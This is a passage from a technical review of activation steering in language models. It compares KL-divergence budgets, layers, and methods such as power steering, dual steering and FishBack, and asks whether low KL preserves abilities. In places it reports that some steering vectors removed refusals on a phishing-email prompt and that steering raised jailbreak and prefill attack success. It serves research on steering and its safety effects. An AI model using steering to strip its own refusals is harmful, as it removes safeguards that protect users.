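A budget tied to a particular steering vector also varies with how that vector is built. When Sadeghi and Becker rebuilt their sentiment vectors from shorter texts, keeping the neutral sentences and relative strength the same, the budget fell from 0.0016 to 0.0008 nats in Llama and from 0.0028 to 0.0021 in Gemma. A round number of nats chosen in advance would not have changed, although it would still mean different things in different models.

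Luo and colleagues use one KL interval for three models, but compare each model's vector with random directions in the same model. Kaneko and colleagues similarly measure every method's gain against its own output at strength zero. These comparisons work even if a nat isn't equivalent across models. It is much harder to use a KL budget to show that one model is easier to steer than another, because the result depends on the tokenizer, the model's confidence and the neutral text.

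### Comparing layers

KL budgets should work better for comparing layers than for comparing models, because layers of the same model share a tokenizer and an unsteered output distribution. On the same neutral text, 0.01 nats is the same amount of change in output whether the vector is added at layer 5 or layer 25.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated their main experiment at ten depths in each model. The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference, Δμ, than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ didn't steer at all. In four of the 59, the ranges of best directions for probing and steering overlapped.

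These results compare directions within a layer under the same KL budget. But each layer had its own budget, again set by the KL of Δμ at a fixed relative strength. For truthfulness in Llama, the budget rose from 0.0004 nats at layer 4 to 0.0062 nats at layer 28. The sweep therefore compares layers at equal relative strength, though their KL differs by a factor of about 15.

A rough correction suggests that the choice of rule could change which layer looks best. For truthfulness, Δμ had an effect of 0.33 at layer 14 of Llama and 0.01 at layer 28. At equal KL, layer 28 would look even worse. For sentiment, the effect rose from 0.85 at layer 14 to 1.14 at layer 28. But if the sentiment budget grew between these layers as much as the truthfulness budget did, steering layer 28 with the layer-14 budget would have an effect of about 0.52, and layer 14 would be the better choice.

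### KL by layer in power steering

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) describes power steering, a method for finding the directions at a source layer that cause the largest change at a later target layer. These directions are the top singular vectors of the Jacobian between the two layers. Power iteration finds a dozen of them with about as much compute as 15 forward passes, without computing the full Jacobian.

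In *Power Steering*, a post about the method, Ayyub maps the KL for pairs of source and target layers in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, Ayyub steered with twelve vectors on a prompt asking for a phishing email and recorded the highest KL between the steered and unsteered outputs. Steering always happens at the source layer, and the target layer only affects which vectors the method finds.

Ayyub used a fixed scale of 10 in most experiments. But the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, where the method operates, have lengths of 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. At the fixed scale, vectors from early source layers produced incoherent text, while those from late layers seemed weak. Ayyub then scaled each vector to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream, which gave more consistent and coherent results.

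KL still varied with depth after this correction. Some pairs with very early source layers had a high KL because the text was incoherent. Source layers in the final third of the model had less effect, and the layers in between most consistently produced a large KL. The direction with the largest response at the target layer did not always have the highest KL, since KL also depends on how the remaining layers transform that response.

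In Llama, by contrast, KL rose from layer 4 to layer 28 at equal relative strength. The two results needn't conflict, because they involve different models, texts and strengths. Power steering also selects the most amplified directions, and an early source layer has more layers after it to amplify them. A mean-difference vector is computed from data and may not be amplified much. A single depth correction is therefore unlikely to work for both kinds of vector, but KL can be measured separately for each.

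In Ayyub's work, a high KL was a useful filter but a poor predictor of how behaviour changed. Ayyub generated text only for pairs with a vector whose KL exceeded 0.5. Some of these vectors removed refusals, while others changed only the formatting or added one nonsensical token before an otherwise ordinary answer. Ayyub tested each vector with only one sign, so the map may omit some strong effects.

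Matching KL would also make the comparison between power steering and CAA more informative. Ayyub and Strand report that power steering had stronger effects than CAA on seven behavioural tests in Qwen3-14B. The post's version of the comparison used two datasets and applied power steering at layer 7 and CAA at layer 22, over the same range of scales. Activations grow with depth, so a vector of the same length probably disturbs the model much more at layer 7 than at layer 22. Power steering also caused more unclear answers at large scales, while CAA never stopped the model from choosing an answer. Some of power steering's advantage may come from disturbing the model more.

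### Ranking layers under both rules

No published study seems to rank the same layers both at equal KL and at equal relative strength, though several come close. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models into a chosen language, tried several strengths at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A mean-difference vector scored over 80% in early layers at a strength of 1, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering severely damaged coherence in early layers but not in late ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found early layers more erratic. Neither result shows whether early layers would still do worse if their strength were lowered to match the KL of later layers.

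*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how sensitive the output is to each layer. It adds ten random vectors at a relative strength of 0.01 and divides the distance the logits move by the length of the added vector. Multiplying the result by that length would give the response at equal relative strength. But distance between logits isn't KL, as the loose bound for chain-of-thought compression showed, and the output may respond differently to random vectors than to concept vectors.

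Sadeghi and Becker tried six strengths for each direction at every layer, so they could probably rank layers under both rules without running any model again, by reading the same curves at one common KL. For truthfulness in Llama, the square law predicts that reaching 0.0013 nats takes a relative strength of about 0.18 at layer 4 and 0.046 at layer 28. A strength of 0.1 at both layers would be roughly half of what the KL budget allows at layer 4 and more than twice what it allows at layer 28.

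## Measuring side effects at an equal change in the target concept

One way to compare interventions is to give each the same KL budget and measure how much the behaviour changes. The reverse design strengthens each intervention until the behaviour has changed by the same amount, then measures how far the rest of the output has moved.

Comparing vectors at an equal change in the target concept suits someone who already knows what behaviour they need. A developer who wants a model to answer in French 95% of the time needs to know which vector reaches 95% with the least damage. Knowing which vector produces the most French at 0.1 nats helps little if none of them reaches 95% at that budget. A KL budget is the better choice when nobody can say how much change is enough, or when the question is whether a vector has a specific effect at all. Random directions, for example, may never produce the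 full behaviour at any strength, so they couldn't be compared with the vector at an equal change in behaviour.

For small changes, the two designs rank vectors in the same order. Under the square law, both depend on a single quantity:

E = (v·∇s)² / vᵀFv

The behaviour change at a fixed KL grows with √E, and the KL at a fixed behaviour change falls as 1/E. A vector with twice the effect at equal KL therefore needs only a quarter of the KL for an equal effect. KL ratios thus exaggerate differences in effect. A vector that needs 1.5 times as much KL as its rival for the same effect would have only about 18% less effect at the same KL. Comparisons at equal KL and at equal effect can rank vectors differently if the changes are large or if the two comparisons measure KL over different tokens.

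### Merging word pairs

The reverse design needs a measure of the concept and a separate measure of everything else. Park and colleagues build both from pairs of tokens such as "run" and "runs", which differ only in the target concept. The concept probability is

total probability of the target forms / total probability of both forms

Merged-pair KL measures the change in everything else. It is KL(unsteered ‖ steered) computed with each pair merged into one item, so moving probability from "run" to "runs" does not increase it, but moving probability from "run" to "to" does.

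Suppose an unsteered model gives "run" 70%, "runs" 10% and "to" 20%, so the concept probability is 12.5%. Interventions A and B both raise it to 50%:

| | "run" | "runs" | "to" | Full KL (nats) | Merged-pair KL | Target-excluded KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0 |

B leaks probability to an unrelated word, which merged-pair KL picks up and target-excluded KL misses.

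### Dual steering at the final layer

Park and colleagues used these measures to compare two ways of steering the final vector λ, just before the unembedding matrix. Both start from a linear probe β, whose score β·λ predicts the concept. Euclidean steering simply adds a multiple of β to λ. Dual steering adds it to the average unembedding row, weighted by the current token probabilities, and looks for the λ that produces this new average. For a small step ε, that means solving

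H Δλ = εβ

where H is the Fisher matrix of the softmax.

They prove that if some final vector has the lowest full KL among all those with a given probe score, dual steering leads to it. That vector also has the lowest merged-pair KL if two further conditions hold. Every pair must split in the same ratio, so if "runs" is four times as probable as "run", "makes" has to be four times as probable as "make". And the probe score alone must determine the concept probability. Full KL then separates into two parts:

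full KL = m × KL(concept) + merged-pair KL

Here m is the total unsteered probability of the pairs, and KL(concept) is the divergence between the unsteered and steered splits within a pair. The first term is the same for all vectors with the same score, so the one with the lowest full KL also has the lowest merged-pair KL. In the example, the first term is 0.25 nats for both interventions.

The equation for Δλ may have no solution when the model is very confident. For example, if nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", H contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother". Adding a small constant to the diagonal of H fixes this but slightly changes the direction.

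The experiments used Gemma-3-4B and web text, at positions where the three most likely next tokens all belonged to the word pairs and together held at least 70% of the probability. The concepts were three verb forms (third person, "-ing" and past tense) and a switch from English to French. Park and colleagues also tested MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, on changes such as cat to dog. Both methods raised the concept probability close to 1, but Euclidean steering often shifted probability to unrelated outputs along the way. After the words "to build and" in a sentence about costs to taxpayers, it promoted "to", whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering generally had the lower merged-pair KL at the same concept probability.

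However, when β was the difference between mean final vectors, which is essentially CAA at the last layer, Euclidean steering kept the pairs' total probability fairly steady for several concepts, and its merged-pair KL was low. It still changed the ranking of the other items more than dual steering did. The case against adding a vector directly is therefore weaker for CAA than for other probes.

The condition on the probe also failed in practice. At the same probe score, vectors from dual steering typically had a lower concept probability than natural contexts. Matching methods on probe score would therefore have been misleading, and the experiments rightly match them on concept probability instead.

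### FishBack at earlier layers

FishBack, the method from Wang and colleagues, extends the idea to layers before the last. Let q be the gradient of the concept score with respect to the activation. Among all displacements δ that raise the score by ρ, so that q·δ = ρ, FishBack looks for the one with the smallest ½δᵀFδ. At the minimum, Fδ has to be a multiple of q, which gives

δ = ρ F⁺q / (qᵀF⁺q)

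The paper writes G for F, so its rule is δh ∝ G⁺q. The pseudoinverse F⁺ inverts F on the directions that affect the output and maps the rest to zero. At the final layer, this rule gives the small step of dual steering.

For example, let F be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, let q = (1, 1), and suppose the score must change by 1. Moving along q requires δ = (0.5, 0.5), which gives a KL of 0.625 nats by the quadratic formula. FishBack gives δ = (0.2, 0.8), with a KL of 0.4 nats. This vector is 17% longer but causes 36% less KL, because most of it lies in the direction that affects the output less.

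The possible gain depends on how unequal the eigenvalues of F are. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, moving along q produces at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times the minimum KL divergence for the same change in the target concept. The example reaches this limit, which is 1.56 there. In GPT-2 small, κ was between 49 million and 95 million, so the limit is above ten million, too high to give much idea of the actual gain. If q is an eigenvector of F, there is no gain, whatever κ is.

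Suppose activations for the two kinds of example follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ. By the same algebra, CAA's mean difference is then Σq, which equals the optimal FishBack direction if Σ is proportional to the inverse of F. This would require activations to vary most in the directions where the output responds least. Lee and Heimersheim's results for GPT-2 suggest the opposite, since vectors that followed the natural variation in activations changed the output more than random ones.

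Wang and colleagues prove that, for small changes, their direction also minimizes merged-pair KL if, as before, the odds are equal in every pair and the concept probability depends only on the probe score. The proof doesn't extend to target-excluded KL. Merged-pair KL also counts probability that moves between verbs, or from verbs to other words, so minimizing it doesn't necessarily minimize target-excluded KL.

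### Results on GPT-2 and two larger models

The first version of the paper tested GPT-2 small on the three verb forms at four layers, for 300 cases in total. Each method steered in up to 30 small steps. Wang and colleagues then found the point where the concept probability matched a given target to within 0.001, and measured merged-pair KL there. The table gives the median ratio of each baseline's KL to FishBack's, and how often FishBack had the lower KL. The last column uses the best of three fixed-direction methods in each case: CAA, Activation Addition, or inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads.

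| Concept probability | Euclidean gradient | CAA | Best fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.51 (81%) | 1.58 (78%) | 1.65 (79%) |
| 0.5 | 1.91 (81%) | 1.42 (78%) | 1.44 (78%) |
| 0.7 | 1.61 (78%) | 1.54 (76%) | 1.52 (74%) |
| 0.9 | 1.32 (73%) | 1.50 (76%) | 1.50 (72%) |

FishBack usually caused less damage, but it lost about a quarter of the comparisons. Its advantage also varied a lot between concepts. At a concept probability of 0.9, the median ratio was 1.82 for third-person forms, where FishBack won 94% of the comparisons, but only 1.16 for the past tense.

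The Euclidean gradient is the cleanest baseline because it also recomputes its direction at every step and differs from FishBack only in leaving out F. CAA is at a further disadvantage because it uses one vector for all contexts, whereas FishBack follows the gradient of the probability that defines success. FishBack took about a minute per context on GPT-2 small to change one next-token distribution.

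The current version adds Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and two more baselines, and calibrates the step size separately for each method. It also replaces merged-pair KL with target-excluded KL. Comparing FishBack with six other methods on three concepts gives up to 18 comparisons per layer. The next table shows the number of comparisons in which FishBack had significantly lower KL after correction for multiple tests, and the share of concept-probability targets that three of the methods reached.

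| Model | Layer | Significant wins | FishBack reached | Euclidean reached | CAA reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 | 10 of 16 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 14 of 16 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 16 of 18 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | 11 | 18 of 18 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 15 of 17 | 98% | 98% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 10 of 18 | 100% | 99.8% | 62% |
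| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 1 of 18 | 99.7% | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 15 of 18 | 75% | 36% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 18 of 18 | 68% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2 of 18 | 69% | 23% | 54% |

### Why the advantage disappears at late layers

In both larger models, the advantage almost vanishes three quarters of the way through the layers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to F, which has only a few directions that matter at that depth and so leaves little room for the correction to help. The remaining gains there support this explanation, since they were largest when the concept direction fell among the directions the output is sensitive to, with rank correlations of 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. GPT-2 small doesn't fit the pattern, since FishBack did better in every comparison at that model's deepest layer.

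The way the experiments apply the direction may also be a cause. The current version modifies the computed solution, F⁺q, to guarantee steady progress towards the target. In the larger models, it always sets the angle between the applied direction and the gradient q to 60 degrees, and uses the computed solution only to choose which way to turn from q. But at the late layers, the computed solution was typically 30 to 35 degrees from q. For the same movement along q, the applied direction therefore goes 2.5 to 3 times as far perpendicular to q as the computed solution would.

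In the quadratic model, a sideways part more than twice the optimal size is worse than none. The sideways part was 1.6 to 1.7 times the computed optimum at the early layers of the larger models, and about twice at the middle layers. This roughly matches the decline in Llama, but not Qwen's perfect score at layer 18. The explanation is tentative because the computed solution includes a damping term that pulls it towards q, so the true optimum may be farther from q. Running the late layers with the computed angle would settle whether the explanation is right.

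The fixed angle also complicates a comparison with dual steering. Wang and colleagues tried using H at earlier layers without accounting for the layers in between. In Qwen3-8B, this gave median KL ratios of 1.41, 1.98 and 3.56 from the earliest to the latest layer. FishBack did better in 82%, 83% and 100% of cases, but only 12 to 22 cases per layer qualified. In Llama-3-8B, the ratios were between 0.98 and 1.33, and none was significant. In the larger models, H barely turned the direction away from q, and the 60-degree rule then enlarged that turn roughly four- or fivefold, which may account for some of the extra KL.

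### How accurate the quadratic approximation is

FishBack depends on ½δᵀFδ approximating KL well. Wang and colleagues check this only on small random models with 4 to 16 dimensions. In these models, the computed direction had a median cosine similarity above 0.997 with the exact minimizer, even for steps far beyond the range in which theory guarantees the approximation. But the models are only an affine map followed by a softmax, without the nonlinear layers that make the problem hard in a transformer.

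The earlier result, that measured KL matches the quadratic prediction for small pushes, concerned one direction at a time. Picozzi also compared two directions in real models, measuring the ratio of the KL caused by the Euclidean gradient to the KL caused by the Fisher-based direction for the same change in an objective. Picozzi computed this ratio from F before steering and compared it with 3,515 measurements covering eleven models, three objectives and three depths. The measured ratio was typically 0.967 times the prediction.

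The prediction got worse as the interventions got larger. At three increasing sizes, the measured ratio averaged 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 times the predicted one, so at the largest size the formula overstates the advantage of the Fisher-based direction by about a third. It still correctly predicts which direction is better in most cases, but it is not reliable for the exact KL at high strength.

Recomputing F and q after every step helps. When Picozzi did this for both methods, the Fisher-based paths accumulated about 11 to 127 times less KL than the Euclidean ones. These totals sum the KL between successive steps, which differs from the KL between the start and the end. The gains are far larger than FishBack's, perhaps partly because Picozzi made smaller changes. Picozzi changed the log-odds of an answer by at most 0.4, which turns an even choice into 60/40, while raising a concept probability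 from 0.1 to 0.9 takes a change of 4.4. FishBack's advantage over the Euclidean gradient also shrank from 2.51 to 1.32 as the target rose.

### What the comparison can miss

Switching from merged-pair to target-excluded KL weakens the evidence from the larger models. The contexts again came from positions where the three most likely tokens were verbs from the list and held at least 70% of the probability, so target-excluded KL only measures changes within the remaining 30% or less. It doesn't detect leakage from verbs to other words, which was the main fault that Park and colleagues found in Euclidean steering. It also wouldn't detect a collapse onto a single verb, such as "makes" replacing every other verb in the list. FishBack still did better in the first GPT-2 experiments, which measured both kinds of damage, so its advantage there isn't an artefact of the measure, but it's unclear whether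 the same is true for Llama and Qwen.

Wang and colleagues also found few suitable contexts, accepting one for every 115 to 332 passages they scanned. The accepted contexts all concern grammar that a single token can resolve, whereas making a model less sycophantic changes whole answers.

Both KL measures use one next-token distribution on the task's own inputs, and a direction with small side effects there may have larger ones elsewhere. Picozzi tested this by building a single reusable vector from four prompts, with F averaged either over those prompts or over four unrelated reference prompts. At an equal change in the objective, using the reference prompts for F caused at most half as much KL on continuations of the reference prompts as using the original four, and about a third to a sixth as much as the Euclidean vector. This test favours the reference-prompt vector, because the continuations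 come from the same prompts used to compute F. Even so, the result suggests using some neutral text to choose the direction, not only to check it afterwards. On new prompts, the vectors moved the objective the right way on average in all 24 settings.

The other weakness is that a comparison counts only if both methods reach the target, and the significance counts above require all four targets. In Qwen3-8B, the Euclidean gradient reached only 23% to 36% of targets, so the result omits most of its failures. At layer 3 of GPT-2 small, Activation Addition reached 13%, so its ratios cover only the few contexts where it was competitive. Omitting these failures probably makes the baselines look better than they are, but the comparison also omits the quarter to a third of Qwen targets that FishBack missed, which favors FishBack.

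Zhang and colleagues found that KL matching also loses cases, because some vectors are too weak to move the output. Matching on the target concept loses cases where the vector is too weak to change the concept, which is what a steering vector is meant to do. Counting a failure to reach the target as a loss for that method would keep these cases in the win rate. For the KL ratios, one could compare the two methods at the highest concept probability that both reach.

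## Whether low KL means that abilities are preserved

A developer who steers a model wants it to keep answering questions correctly, writing coherent text and behaving as before on unrelated requests. KL divergence measures this only indirectly, because the output distribution can change without making any answer worse.

### What a KL limit guarantees

A low KL limits how much a single answer can change. By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's probability can change by more than √(KL/2), which is 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats and 7 at 0.01 nats. To guarantee that steering lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at most 1 point, the KL would have to be at most 0.0002 nats. Even the limit that Azizi and colleagues used is five times that.

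The guarantee covers only sampled answers, and only if the experimenter measures KL on the same questions. For longer answers, the formula uses the total KL across all tokens, so a 200-token answer at 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats, where the inequality no longer guarantees anything.

Reducing the steering strength may also lower KL by more than it reduces the loss of ability. Under the square law, a tenfold cut in strength cuts KL a hundredfold, but it might cut the loss of accuracy only tenfold. Steering can also improve abilities, and KL is positive whether they improve or decline. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) that weak steering sometimes raised scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain.

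Averaging KL over tokens makes it even less informative. Suppose a maths solution has 100 tokens, ten of them digits that have to be right, and steering lowers the probability of each correct digit from 99% to 90%. The KL at each digit is 0.07 nats, so the average is only 0.007. The chance of getting all ten digits right falls from 90% to 35% if the model samples its tokens, but stays the same if it always picks the most probable token.

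Harmless rewording can produce a higher KL than that. If steering swaps the probabilities of two synonyms at a single position, from 90/10 to 10/90, the average KL over the same 100 tokens is 0.018 nats. This is two and a half times as high, though the swap has no effect on whether the solution is correct.

An average can also hide a large change at one important token. If steering lowers the probability that a response opens with a refusal from 95% to 10%, the KL at that token is 2 nats. Averaged over a 200-token response with no other changes, that is 0.01 nats per token, the smallest budget that Kaneko and colleagues used. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. When the models were steered towards compliance or JSON output, KL was highest in the first few tokens of a response and then quickly settled.

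### Limiting the loss of accuracy directly

Raj set the limit on accuracy instead of KL. The study used CAA vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then tried multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

Raj judged each multiplier by the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). A multiplier was acceptable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that change stayed above the limit on every benchmark. The limit was set at −1, −3 or −5 percentage points. Raj picked the acceptable multiplier with the largest effect on behaviour, froze it, and repeated all the measurements on new questions.

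Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 cases for each limit. A frozen setting survived if it still changed the behaviour and met the accuracy limit on all three benchmarks.

| Accuracy-loss limit | Cases with any steering | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

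The failures at 1 point came almost entirely from the accuracy limit. The behavioural effect held up in 23 of 24 cases, but only 9 settings met the limit again. Across all frozen settings, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data.

Some of these failures are probably statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval is about ±1 point, so the vector would fail the strictest limit about half the time on that benchmark alone. Choosing the strongest setting that passes also favours settings that passed by luck.

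### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on tasks not used to choose them. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The test used only 64 questions, so each question counts for 1.6 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in only 14 of 56 cases. On WikiText-2, perplexity rose by 6.63% on average.

The GSM8K result may differ from the others because the model writes out a solution while the vector acts on every token, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. In a multiple-choice test, steering has to change one decision to cause an error.

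The 6.63% rise in perplexity means that the model's cross-entropy on Wikipedia text rose by about 0.064 nats per token. In an imperfect model, this rise differs from the KL by a linear term, but averaging over both steering directions should cancel much of that term. These settings therefore probably had a KL of very roughly 0.06 nats on neutral text. If so, an ordinary KL budget of 0.05 or 0.1 nats would not have prevented the loss on GSM8K. However, a few strong settings could account for much of both averages, so we can infer little from this about any one vector.

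For open-ended answers, Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour. A language model that wasn't given the steering condition graded each answer from 0 to 4 on how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both increased it, which looks more like general disturbance than control of the behaviour. The scores also leave out the worst failures, because Raj excluded from grading the prompts on which Llama 3.1 kept writing past 4,096 tokens. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when it was steered against refusal and on 5 of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination.

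Steering one behaviour also affected others. When Raj added a vector for one behaviour about two fifths of the way through the model, at a relative strength of 0.20, the probability of another behaviour changed by an average of 3.6 percentage points. At other depths, the average change was 0.6 to 1.6 points. General benchmarks can easily miss such changes. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) more successful, but typically changed accuracy on MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA by less than 5 points.

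### Raj's random controls

Raj compared the frozen settings with random directions of equal length and equal off-target KL. A third control used directions built from the same examples with randomly shuffled labels. Overall, KL matching succeeded in 94.7% of attempts.

The averages below combine Raj's results for the four models, and the corresponding average for CAA is 0.124. The last column gives the share of settings where CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of the random directions. With only 20 random directions, this is close to beating the best one.

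| Control | Average effect | CAA above the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

The three controls all have near-zero averages, but the last column shows that they aren't equally weak. A random direction rivalled the CAA vector more often at equal KL than at equal length. In Mistral, CAA beat the threshold in every setting at equal length but in only 80% of settings at equal KL. One would expect this if random directions have to be longer to reach the same KL. The shuffled directions do best of the three, probably because many are near copies of the real vector, as in the SteerCheck audit.

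Raj reports only behavioural effects for these controls. Testing the model on GSM8K with the KL-matched directions as well would show whether vectors that change the output distribution by the same amount also lower accuracy by the same amount.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, lowered KL by changing the model instead of the vector. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model while it is being steered. For most training batches, they add a steering vector with a random strength and sign, and train the model to minimize

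KL( steered model ‖ original unsteered model )

on ordinary questions. The vectors come from contrasts between concepts such as crime or anger and harmless ones such as tennis. Some batches have no steering, which helps the model keep its abilities when nobody steers it.

After training Llama-2-7b-chat this way, they steered it to be more cautious about harmful requests. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. They also measured how often the model fell to jailbreak prompts and to "prefill" attacks, which write the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Each cell gives the original model's result first, then the trained model's.

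| Steering strength | MT-Bench | Jailbreak success (%) | Prefill success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53, 6.63 | 20.3, 20.4 | 92, 90 |
| 0.5 | 6.05, 6.43 | 19.3, 17.7 | 86, 88 |
| 0.75 | 4.67, 5.17 | 17.6, 17.6 | 74, 74 |

At strength 0.5, steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points, while the trained model scored only 0.10 below the original's unsteered score. At 0.75, the original and trained models scored 1.86 and 1.36 points below that same baseline, so training prevented only about a quarter of the loss. Both models resisted attacks equally well at 0.75.

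The training targeted KL, and the steered model's general ability improved. This is better evidence of a link between KL and ability than a correlation would be. But Stickland and colleagues don't report the KL before and after training. The loss of ability that remained at 0.75 could mean that KL was still high, or that ability fell even though KL was low.

The safety gains from steering alone were modest. According to the abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks. But in the main results table, the best combination of KL-then-steer and separate safety training lowers jailbreak success by about a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%, and the safety training alone lowers it to 14.3%.

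Steering still worked on a model trained to ignore steering vectors, probably because the training used ordinary questions, which look very different from jailbreak prompts. When steered against sycophancy at a given strength, the same model also chose the user's suggested answer less often than the original model did and answered more TruthfulQA questions correctly. So a vector that hardly changes the output on ordinary text can still have large effects on unusual prompts, and a KL budget doesn't ensure that those effects are good.

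### Coherent text and lost knowledge

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tracked several measures as they increased the steering strength. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Their simplest method adds the same vector to every token's activation. Two selective methods change only the activations whose component along the steering direction is below a threshold. The target method moves that component to a fixed value, and the mirror method reflects it across the threshold.

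The study measured how far steering moved the activations and how probable the steered text was under the unsteered model. The second measure is cross-entropy. KL(steered ‖ unsteered) equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the steered model's outputs, so repetitive text can have lower cross-entropy than ordinary text even when its KL is higher. The unsteered model also had a different system prompt, which asked for honesty or compassion, so the measure shows how close the steered text comes to the desired behaviour.

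With the fixed vector, the activations moved further as strength increased. In Llama, cross-entropy for compassion fell to a minimum near the best strength and then rose, so it was a better guide to when to stop than the size of the activation change. Cross-entropy for honesty rose at higher strengths. With the selective methods, the size of the activation change stayed fairly constant, and cross-entropy was again lowest near the best setting. Cross-entropy was less useful in Qwen, where the selective methods raised the honesty score from 31 to 54 and 66 out of 100 but left cross-entropy for honesty near the level of the dishonest text.

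The next table compares the three methods in Llama at their chosen strengths. A language model graded honesty or compassion and, separately, coherence. Without steering, the honest and compassionate versions of the model scored 94 to 95 for coherence, and MMLU accuracy was 82.2%.

| Goal | Method | Honesty or compassion | Coherence | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
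| Honesty | Target | 77 | 87 | 66 |
| Honesty | Mirror | 62 | 89 | 79 |
| Compassion | Fixed vector | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | 91 | 78 |
| Compassion | Mirror | 71 | 95 | 82 |

For honesty, the fixed vector and the mirror method were equally coherent but about 10 points apart on MMLU. The distance that activations moved didn't predict the loss of accuracy any better than coherence did. The target method moved them only about a third as far along the honesty direction as the fixed vector did, but lost slightly more accuracy.

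The mismatch arises partly because Herbster and colleagues measured coherence and activation changes on the prompts about honesty, while MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions. They found that many tokens in ordinary text fall below the honesty threshold in Llama, so the target method steers them although they need no correction. In Qwen, the same method lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points. Measuring KL on neutral text would probably have revealed the problem in Llama, which is a good reason to measure it alongside coherence on the task.

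Some damage from steering appears only in longer conversations. Over ten turns, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed compassion vector, but stayed stable with the mirror method. Measuring KL at a single next token, or on text from the unsteered model, could easily miss this repetition.

Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between fluency and usefulness when they compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompting and fine-tuning, in two Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, A-PSR, a method that learns how strongly to steer each token, lowered fluency by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered the relevance of answers to the instruction by 0.48. With a plain mean-difference vector, both fell by about 0.26. KL isn't among the study's 15 measures, but the ranking of the methods depended on the side effect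 measured, so no single number, including KL, could reproduce all the rankings.

### Correlations between KL and lost ability

No published study seems to report how KL on neutral text correlates with drops in benchmark scores across steering vectors. The closest figures are Raj's for relative strength. Across 56 cases, relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in cross-entropy on WikiText-2 and 0.57 with the drop in GSM8K score. An output-based measure like KL might correlate more strongly, but Raj doesn't report that comparison.

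Fine-tuning research has measured correlations between KL and forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In a small experiment, they trained a network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting is explained by a quadratic curve fitted to each measure, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

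| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Distance between activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.34–0.58 |

They also tested the link between KL and forgetting by intervening on KL. Many sets of digit labels give perfect odd–even accuracy, and training on the set that required the least KL caused the least forgetting of any method they tried. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL predicted forgetting on six benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, with an R² of 0.71.

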